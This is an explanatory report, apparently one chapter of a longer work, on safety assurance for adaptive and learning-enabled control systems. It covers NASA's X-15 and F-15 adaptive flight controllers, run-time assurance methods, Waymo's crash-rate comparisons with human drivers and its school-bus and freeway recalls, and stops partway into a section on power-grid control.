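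NASA reopened the case because designers were again considering adaptive control for spacecraft. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the wingtip motor, which nobody had tested for high altitude, and to the failure of the aircraft's design and ground control to alert Adams to the malfunctions. They think the flight could very probably have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. But they attribute the break-up itself to the MH-96's oscillation, which Adams would probably have prevented if he had disengaged the controller when he switched to manual control.

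Engineers knew about the oscillation and considered it harmless, as it usually was when nothing else had failed. NASA (2015) notes in its account of the reanalysis that a pencil-and-paper method of the period predicts the behaviour, and that designers relying only on simulation might miss it. NASA chose a more modest form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket, which adjusts the response of a fixed controller when the tracking error is excessive or unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers tested it on an F/A-18 in 2013, over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

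### A neural network in an F-15

NASA tested learning networks in a piloted F-15, with conventional control laws as the fallback. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) describes how the project justified this. The conventional laws ran on four redundant computers, with software at level A. The network ran on a single computer at level B and could only add corrections to the conventional commands. The team tried to prove the combination stable with Lyapunov methods, but the results were inconclusive. They instead assumed that the network's output could jump to its extreme at any moment, and designed limits to make such a jump survivable.

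The main protection was a "floating limiter", a window around the network's command. The command could change quickly inside the window. At the edge, the window moved only at a fixed slow rate, and the limiter could signal the network to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge too long, or reached a fixed outer limit, control faded back to the conventional laws over one second. Even the worst possible error was not allowed to jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. A second monitor estimated the loads at 40 points on the airframe and disconnected the network if any load exceeded its design limit.

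*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes tests in 2006 in which the network learned in real time while engineers injected failures. One failure made the aircraft less stable, and another froze part of the tail. The floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. Bosworth, who summarised the tests for NASA, attributes the safety disconnections to very aggressive pilot inputs. He reports that the weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not spoil the learning.

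The network improved stability after the destabilising failure. When the tail surface was frozen, it gave little or no benefit and made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive late and make the motion worse. Engineers later flew a redesigned network that performed significantly better. The limiter supported a claim that the network could not do much harm, but flights were still needed to establish whether it helped.

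### What certification lacked

Airliners already use one kind of adaptation, gain scheduling. Engineers calculate a set of gains for each combination of speed, altitude and configuration, store them in a table, and test each set conventionally. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, found that the FAA had certified no other kind of adaptive flight control for civil airspace. He compared adaptive control with 25 topics in the aviation software standard, then DO-178B, and judged only six to be harder than usual. These include defining requirements and writing test cases, on which much of the other evidence depends.

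The usual measures of how far a controller's gain or timing can change before it becomes unstable assume fixed gains, but an adaptive controller changes its own. A Lyapunov proof can show that an adaptive controller eventually settles, but not that it settles soon enough to save the aircraft. The proof also needs a mathematical description of the aircraft, and the damage that makes adaptation useful can make that description wrong. Exhaustive simulation can't replace the proof, because testing every combination of ten uncertain quantities with five values each already takes almost 10 million runs.

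Good control can also leave the learning algorithm with too little information. Once the aircraft flies steadily, errors and control movements are small, and much of the remaining signal is sensor noise. An algorithm that keeps learning then fits its weights to the noise and can become unstable. Engineers can stop the learning when the error is low, or add a small disturbance that keeps the data informative but makes the flight less smooth.

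*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-sponsored study, identifies a more basic difficulty. A test compares an output with the expected one, but the expected output of an adaptive controller depends on what it has learned so far, which the tester can't observe directly. The study recommends keeping every learned parameter within a range that engineers have verified, specifying when adaptation may start, and providing a fallback if a parameter leaves its range. It warns that the jump back to default settings can itself be dangerous, and that some designs may have no usable backup once adaptation has failed. According to the study, no technique existed for dividing the possible learned settings into a manageable number of groups that behave alike, or for measuring how many of those settings the tests had covered.

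### Checking each new configuration at run time

In another approach, from research on self-adaptive software, the system verifies a new configuration before adopting it. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a version called ENTRUST. Before deployment, engineers verify the MAPE-K loop itself and write an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation, leaving gaps for the evidence that depends on the configuration. At run time, software builds a probabilistic model of each candidate configuration and calculates whether it meets the requirements. It then selects a configuration and adds the results to the assurance case.

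Their main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures, say, salinity. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 accurate readings and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. Among the configurations that satisfy both rules, it must choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy used and travel time. If it finds none within two seconds of a change in a sensor's reading rate, it must stop.

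These sensor figures are invented to show the calculation. Sensor A takes 6 readings a second at 3 joules each, B takes 5 at 2 joules, and C takes 4 at 2 joules. At 2 m/s, 90% of readings are accurate, and at 3 m/s, 80% are. Let the cost be the energy plus 200 divided by the speed. Seven combinations of sensors and two speeds give 14 configurations. The best is B and C at 3 m/s, which gives 24 accurate readings for 60 joules over 10 metres.

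Then a fault cuts sensor C to one reading a second. The table shows four of the 14 new results.

| Configuration | Accurate readings per 10 m | Energy per 10 m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C at 3 m/s (in use) | 16 (too few) | 40 J | not eligible |
| A and B at 3 m/s | 29.3 | 93 J | 160 |
| All three at 2 m/s | 54 | 150 J (too much) | not eligible |
| B alone at 2 m/s | 22.5 | 50 J | 150 |

Six configurations satisfy both rules, and B alone at 2 m/s is the cheapest. The vehicle switches C off, slows down, and stores the calculation as evidence for the new configuration.

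The evidence depends on the model being accurate. If only 75% of B's readings are accurate at 2 m/s, the vehicle collects fewer than 19 accurate readings per stretch while its assurance case shows 22.5. The 22.5 is also an average, so even with a correct model, about one stretch in 30 would have fewer than 20 accurate readings by chance, if errors are independent. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements and the vehicle's low-level control are correct. Their second example, a currency-trading service, also has an easy fallback because it can skip the trade, but a power grid has no equivalent.

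### Assurance that continues in service

ENTRUST updates the part of the argument that concerns the configuration. Danny Weyns, one of its designers, and colleagues use the term "perpetual assurance" for a broader process in which people and software keep producing evidence throughout a system's life. Software can recalculate a failure probability within seconds, but only people can decide that a requirement was wrong or that the model omits a hazard. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a similar approach in 2015, called dynamic safety cases, in which engineers link claims to measurements taken in operation. A measurement that contradicts an assumption prompts a review of the claims that depend on that assumption.

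Quantified assurance in service puts a number and a confidence level on such a claim. In the vehicle example, B alone at 2 m/s satisfies the rule on average only if at least 80% of its readings are accurate. If 18 of the first 20 checked readings are accurate, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is only 72%. If 90 of 100 are accurate, the bound rises to 84%, which is above the required 80%.

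This works for quantities the system can measure often, but not for rare disasters. It also works poorly if the system changes often. A vehicle that reconfigured itself after every 20 checked readings would never reach the second bound unless old evidence carried over.

### Learning inside the loop

So far the learned or adjustable part has been the controller. The managing system, which decides how to adapt, can also use learning. The 2021 survey *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* found that researchers mostly use learning to update adaptation rules and policies, or to manage resources.

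Using a learned model to choose which configurations to verify keeps the safety argument largely intact. The number of configurations grows very quickly, and with ten sensors and 20 speeds the underwater vehicle would have 20,460. If checking each took a hundredth of a second, the vehicle could check only 200 within its two-second limit. In 2019, Federico Quin, Weyns and colleagues proposed that a learned model pick a promising subset for the verifier to analyse. If the model picks badly, the system may settle for a worse configuration or stop unnecessarily, but it does not adopt one that the verifier rejected.

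When the learner's choice takes effect without that check, its past test results are weak evidence, because they describe its old parameters. The performance of the configurations it chooses from can also change. If marine growth slowly dulls all the vehicle's sensors, configurations that used to meet the requirements will stop meeting them, and eventually none may. A learner trained to sort configurations into known grades has no category for one that is worse, or better, than anything in its training data. Omid Gheibi and Weyns studied this problem in a 2024 paper, using a simulated sensor network. Their system looks for new categories and retrains the learner, and a person helps rank the new categories against the old ones.

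A learner's decisions also determine which data it receives. After the fault, the vehicle switches sensor C off, so it gets no more readings from C and cannot detect a recovery. Even if the original drop was a brief glitch, C stays off permanently. The vehicle could turn C on occasionally to test it, which would use a little energy, but the equivalent experiment may be unacceptable in other systems, such as an insulin pump that would have to give an unusual dose to find out whether the patient's response had changed. A training log from such a system may look reassuring because it contains few examples of the options the learner avoids.

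Two adaptive parts can also react to each other. Suppose two controllers measure the same error and each applies a correction 1.2 times its size. Either one alone overshoots by 20% and settles within a few steps. Together they apply a correction 2.4 times the error, so an error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, and exceeds 28 after ten steps. Testing each controller alone would not reveal this. Bosworth describes this kind of interaction in the F-15, where the pilot and the network were both adapting to the frozen tail surface.

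When a language model manages adaptation, engineers can't list its possible outputs in advance. A 2024 research roadmap by Jialong Li and colleagues covers the use of generative AI within the steps of the MAPE-K loop and to help people understand and direct self-adaptive systems. In the same year, Raghav Donakanti and colleagues proposed that a language model take over much of the analysis and planning, and demonstrated this on a simulated web server. A poor choice that lasts a minute is tolerable in a web server but not in a brake. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 rule that an independent checker decides whether to accept foundation models' drafts would also suit adaptation plans, but only those the checker's model can represent. If a language model proposed an inventive response to a failure that nobody had modelled, that response would be the hardest to check.

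### Prove everything, check each change, or forbid change

Engineers can prove in advance that every configuration the system could reach is safe. In the notation of formal verification, this extends the statement about a network f to all the weights w that it may learn:

f(x, w) ∈ Y for every x in X and every w in W

A proof that covers every parameter setting w in a set W stays valid however badly the learning goes, as long as software keeps w inside W, and nothing has to be decided during an emergency. Gain schedules work in roughly this way, though engineers usually test them rather than prove them safe. The approach suits a few adjustable numbers, such as the insulin sensitivity a pump assumes, kept within fixed limits, but it suits whole networks poorly. If one weight multiplies an input of up to 10 and may drift by 0.1, the output may change by 1. With 100 such weights, it may change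 by 100, and the proof will probably fail unless W is so small that the network can learn very little. Engineers also have to cover the switches between configurations and any other adaptive part that may be changing at the same time.

If the system verifies each change as it happens, designers do not have to foresee every configuration. The system uses current measurements to check the configuration it is about to adopt, so it can respond to faults that designers never listed individually. However, the check must finish in time, and it relies on a model that may be least accurate just after something has broken. An underwater vehicle can wait on the seabed while its software calculates, but an aircraft in a dive has seconds. This option therefore also needs a verified fallback that can keep the system safe during the check.

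If a system is forbidden to change in service, the safety evidence still applies, because the version in use is the one engineers tested. If something goes wrong, investigators know exactly which version was running, and regulators can use their existing process. Improvements can still arrive as tested releases, such as software updates to a fleet of cars or changes under a medical device's pre-approved plan. Forbidding change in service is the strongest position for a component whose errors can kill and whose correct behaviour nobody can specify, such as a pedestrian detector, because no run-time check could establish that its new weights still recognise pedestrians.

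A controller that is forbidden to change may also become unsafe when conditions change. NASA cites a review of launch-vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002 in which better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of those that began with some other malfunction. If an aircraft's tail jams in flight, the next software release will come too late. NASA's F-15 kept its conventional controller fixed and let the learned part change only its corrections, while limiters restricted the size of those corrections whatever the network had learned. Other designers could copy this arrangement. It can justify some learning in service without a proof about the network, provided that a small correction is enough to help and the fixed controller can fly the aircraft alone. If the aircraft is so badly damaged that only the network can control it, disconnecting the network is no longer a safe response.

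## What does experience with driverless cars show?

Engineers update driverless taxis through software releases, which they test and then install across a whole fleet. These taxis have produced more public evidence than any other learning-enabled system whose errors can kill. Most of it comes from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, that carries paying passengers in more than ten American cities with no one in the driver's seat.

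### Which parts are learned

In the usual design, information passes through a series of programs. Companies differ in how much of the series they train, and few publish the details, so the table shows only common practice.

| Stage | What it does | How engineers usually build it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Matches sensor readings to a stored map to find the car's position | Mostly conventional software |
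| Perception | Turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of nearby objects | Trained networks |
| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds | Trained networks |
| Planning | Chooses the car's path and speed | Written rules and search, increasingly with trained networks |
| Control | Turns the path into steering and braking | Conventional software |

A backup system can stop the car if the main computer fails. Remote workers can answer questions the software sends them about a confusing scene.

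Failures can occur at the boundaries between stages. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The perception software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, the system discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing its path. The safety driver was looking away from the road.

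An end-to-end model replaces most of the series with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving, adjusting weights throughout the network to reduce errors in the final path. The network doesn't have to reduce a person to a label and a position, so it need not lose information as Uber's software did. Tesla moved its city driving software to this design in 2024.

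A modular safety argument makes claims about intermediate outputs that an end-to-end car may not have. The safety case for the pedestrian brake, for example, relied on a claim that the network reports a pedestrian at least 25 metres ahead. Engineers can add an output that draws boxes around pedestrians, but the driving output need not depend on the boxes. The network could mark a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if the road were empty, so a good detection score would be weak evidence that the car drives safely.

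Engineers then have to argue from the behaviour of the whole car or add an independent check on its path. In December 2025, Waymo described a mixture of the designs. Waymo trains a large model end to end but keeps explicit objects and road features inside it, and separate software on the car checks the paths the model proposes. That check restores one useful boundary between components, but it still needs to know where the obstacles are. If it gets their positions from the same network, it has the same weakness as a Simplex switch that relies on the learned detector.

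Fleet records don't yet show which design is safer. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo is the only company that discloses how far its driverless cars travel, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the others.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

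| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
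| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

The expected numbers depend on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and then makes three adjustments.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must be measured in the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts its own cars and their miles, so it must compare them with the human rate per vehicle. In the United States in 2022, this rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the lower number would make a fleet that crashed as often as average drivers look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

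Waymo then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. For example, if a city has 4 crashes per million miles in its centre and 1 in its outskirts, people who do 20% of their driving in the centre average 1.6. If Waymo does 80% of its driving there, the fair benchmark is 3.4.

The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which a federal study estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Waymo's reports are more complete because federal rules require them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the airbag benchmark, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on the estimate.

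The count of serious injuries is less certain than the others. Waymo needs a police report to confirm such a crash, and it classifies a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. One or two missing cases would be few compared with the 58 expected, but the 95% figure is based on only about three events.

### What independent analysts found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To make the comparison fair, the study counted only the driverless crashes that an ordinary person would have reported, instead of raising the human crash numbers.

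The three researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were off public roads, under manual control or not actual crashes left 736 with usable descriptions. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver, over about 50 million miles.

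That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a 68% reduction (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes fell by 81%. The judgement about what people report is subjective, but police were involved in 68% of the crashes coded yes and 16% of those coded no, which suggests it was reasonable.

Waymo and the IIHS report very similar reductions in injury crashes, although their estimates of the human injury crash rate differ. The IIHS estimates 1.49 per million miles and Waymo estimates 3.77. In San Francisco, the two figures are 1.27 and 6.71. Much of the gap probably arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to dense streets, while the IIHS averages over a whole urban area. Because two such different methods agree, a large reduction is hard to dismiss, though the exact percentage for any one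 city remains uncertain. In Austin, the IIHS found Waymo's overall crash rate slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. The cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore found no sign that the cars cause extra collisions by braking oddly.

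### Objections to the comparison

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), several researchers explain why they were unconvinced at the start of the year. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he had seen no unbiased analysis. The IIHS study, six months later, answers much of that complaint, but other objections remain.

One objection to the injury figures is that the cars are often empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because it shows that the cars have fewer violent collisions, so the drop in injuries isn't only due to empty cars.

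Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark partly addresses this. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with a limit of 25 or below, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and there are no mileage data by speed limit to correct for the difference.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries on today's roads. A careful driver choosing between driving and hailing a Waymo would want a stricter benchmark based on sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel.

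Comparing robotaxis with the professional drivers they would replace is also sound, but it needs better data. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, a study with researchers at Hunter College, estimated that Waymo's national rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of taxis and other hired cars in New York. That figure is doubtful, because a note in Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* reports that the researchers found discrepancies in the city's data on those crashes.

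Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks companies should restart their count of crashes and miles after every major software update, since a bad release could undo a good record. Waymo pools data across releases because smaller samples give less certain results, but that reason was stronger when its fleet was small. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's cars added about 144 million miles, or 3.7 million a week. Over the distance they cover in six weeks at that rate, human drivers would have about 84 injury crashes and Waymo about 15. A release that lost half of this advantage would stand out, so Waymo could now publish injury crashes by release.

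### Why the record says little about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately and agrees that it has not driven far enough to judge them. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that would show a death rate no worse than the human one, but only if a single version of the software had driven them all without a death. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. At 95% confidence, two fatal crashes in that distance are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

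Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated fewer miles per death than the US average of 80 million. The comparison is unreliable because the numbers are small and the human death rate varies so much. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, found that drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. Surface streets had 2.3 times the rate of freeways, and weekend nights 6.2 times the rate of weekday daytimes.

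Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. At 3.7 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about nine years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulation. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that Waymo would prevent many deaths that people cause. The study can't show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of a kind that people don't, because it only included crashes between human drivers.

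### Waymo's safety case

Waymo does not use its crash statistics to decide whether to release new software. It makes that decision against a safety case, whose top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers at the company published the structure in 2023. They sort hazards into three layers:

- architectural hazards, such as a failed sensor or computer
- behavioural hazards, where everything works but the car drives badly
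- operational hazards in service, such as a remote worker giving wrong advice

Waymo sets acceptance criteria across these layers and tests each candidate release against them, partly with its simulated collision tests. Reviewers then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The crash record after release is a check on this process, because more crashes than expected would mean the criteria were wrong.

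This is close to what UL 4600 calls for, and publishing the reasoning lets critics examine it. However, Waymo has published the structure and criteria of its safety case but not the evidence for a particular release. SMIRK's complete case is public, so readers could find that its developers required 99% and then checked against a looser limit. Only Waymo and its auditors can look for a similar mistake in Waymo's case.

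### The school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. Between May and November 2025, the Atlanta school district recorded six Waymo cars driving past such buses. The Austin district recorded 19 such cases by late November, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles.

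In the filing quoted by *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo attributed the violations to a design meant to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move on to get out of the way. Waymo added that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working throughout.

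On this account, the car detected the bus, but two reasonable requirements conflicted and the software prioritized the wrong one. Conventional software can fail in the same way, and Waymo did not attribute this fault to a learned component. In ISO 21448 terms, the function worked as built but was inadequate for the situation.

Waymo finished installing an update on 17 November 2025. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The Austin school district said it had issued a 20th citation by 1 December, after the update (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo not to operate during the hours when children board and leave buses, but Waymo refused.

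A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car stopped for an Austin school bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended arms. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Updating the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented this, because the error came from the worker who was supposed to resolve the doubt.

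In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

That record is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of violations is below one in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters in a row without one. Waymo can presumably count its encounters from its logs. If it published the number, outsiders could check both the improvement and Peña's claim about human drivers.

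### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused its freeway service and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the recall filing said the cars may have wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

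A car that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid a lorry has a planning problem, while one that does not recognise the work zone has a perception problem. The quoted part of the filing does not distinguish the two or mention training, so an outsider can't tell what kind of evidence would show that the remedy works.

Waymo resumed freeway rides from late July after a software update. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public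 safety" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, and said nobody had been hurt.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other covers intersections where an officer directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

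The main crash comparison excludes freeways, so it does not show how safe driverless cars are there. A mistake at 65 miles per hour leaves much less time to stop than one at 25, and freeway work zones have people on foot where there are normally none.

### When the fallback does the harm

The Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is the clearest case of a safety manoeuvre causing injury. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

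Cruise explained the second movement when it recalled 950 cars the next month. The software had wrongly registered a side collision, and the car was programmed to clear the traffic lane after such a collision rather than stay where it was. That response is sensible for most minor side collisions, but the designers' safe state depended on the software correctly identifying what had just happened.

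The month before the accident, Cruise had reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the accident, partly because regulators concluded that the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. The low collision rate did not indicate the risk of this failure, and a million miles was far too few to reveal many others like it.

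Stopping can also cause trouble. When a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. One stationary car is usually a small hazard, but here many cars stopped at once in response to the same event.

### How regulators act on fleet software

American regulators do not approve a driverless car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but include no driving test for software. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new technologies in advance but investigates possible defects afterwards (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

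Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. If reports or complaints suggest a defect, the agency investigates, and the manufacturer may recall the vehicles voluntarily or under an order. Customers usually have to take a recalled car to a garage, but Waymo owns its fleet and can update it remotely. It had therefore already installed what it believed was a fix for the school-bus software when it filed the recall. The filing still puts a stated cause and remedy on the public record, and it lets NHTSA open a query if the remedy does not work.

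This system is slow. Eleven months passed between the school-bus recall and the query. California's DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, acted six days after the cars entered the Burlingame work zone. Rules it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Before that, the DMV's main option when it objected to one kind of driving was to suspend the company's permit.

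In the European Union and other places that use the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Technical experts test examples for the authority, and other countries accept the approval. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. EU rules from 2022 extend approval to vehicles without drivers, at first for up to 1,500 of each type a year. The authority examines the maker's safety concept, audits how the maker manages safety, and tests the vehicle. The maker must also report on how the vehicle performs in service.

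The rules for software updates differ too. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must judge whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, obtain an extension of the approval. This would delay a harmful update, but it could also delay the fix for one. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving, based on safety cases and audits, and sent it on for a vote planned for June. A UN regulation takes at least six months after adoption to enter into force, so the older rules still applied in late 2026.

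Approval in advance probably would not have caught the school-bus fault. An authority can run only a limited set of tests, and the cars stopped for buses at first. In a test with an approaching bus, the cars would have passed many times before the priority rule applied. Advance approval does give an official the right to ask for evidence about school buses before any child is exposed to the risk, a right that no federal official in the United States had.

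### A good average and a known fault

Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have also repeatedly done something dangerous that the company knew about and had tried to fix.

The second problem would barely affect the crash record. Suppose one illegal pass of a school bus in 1,000 injured a child. The 20 passes in Austin would cause 0.02 injuries on average, compared with the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided. The fleet could keep passing buses for years without noticeably changing the percentage, so the average cannot show that the fault is small or gone.

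Waymo can argue that without its cars on the road, people would drive those trips instead, and people crash more and also pass stopped school buses. This is a strong argument against banning the whole fleet but a much weaker reason to tolerate a particular fault, because the company can often correct the fault, or avoid the situation, and keep nearly all the benefit. If Waymo had stayed away from schools at the hours Austin requested, it would have lost some trips but removed the risk while engineers tested the update.

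The failed remedies also weaken the safety case, because a company that often updates its software relies on the claim that it finds and corrects faults. Violations that continue after a recall are evidence against that claim, whatever the injury rate, and should lower confidence in the next fix. California's order follows the same reasoning. It lets Waymo keep driving on surface streets, where the evidence is good, but bars it from freeways, where there is little evidence and a known fault, until the company shows that its cars recognise and respond to work zones.

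## How do power grids change the problem?

Nobody can take an electricity grid out of service while engineers fix its software. California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways because their passengers had other ways to travel. But engineers know the equations that govern a grid, so software can often calculate what a learned controller's proposed action would do before anyone carries it out, whereas no calculation can confirm that a car's camera has found every pedestrian.

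### What a grid controller must do

Wires store no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply what customers use, second by second. Most large generators on a grid turn in step, which sets the frequency of the alternating current at 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If a power station fails, the others slow down as the energy in their spinning parts makes up the shortfall. The frequency at first falls, in hertz per second, by

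f₀ × P / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, P the missing power, S the capacity of the generators still running, and H the number of seconds for which their spinning energy could supply full output. Suppose 1,000 MW fails on a 60-hertz grid with 50,000 MW still running and an H of 4 seconds. The frequency falls by 0.15 hertz per second, so without any response it drops half a hertz in 3.3 seconds. In much of North America, relays start disconnecting customers at about that point.

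A controller also has to keep the voltage within limits, typically 5% above or below its normal value. Voltage differs from place to place, so corrections have to be local.

The grid must also survive the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a grid of N elements has to work with N − 1. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 60 MW each. Both look safe, but if one fails, the flow on the other becomes

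60 + d × 60

where d is the share of the lost line's power that moves to the survivor. With only two lines d is 1, so the survivor carries 120 MW. To satisfy the rule, the operator must limit the pair to 100 MW in total. In a larger network the power spreads over many lines, and engineers calculate a value of d for each pair.

The rule exists because faults spread. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment disconnects it before it is damaged or touches a tree. Its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. Voltage problems can also cascade. In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, high voltage made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage even higher, and Spain and Portugal lost power in about half a minute.

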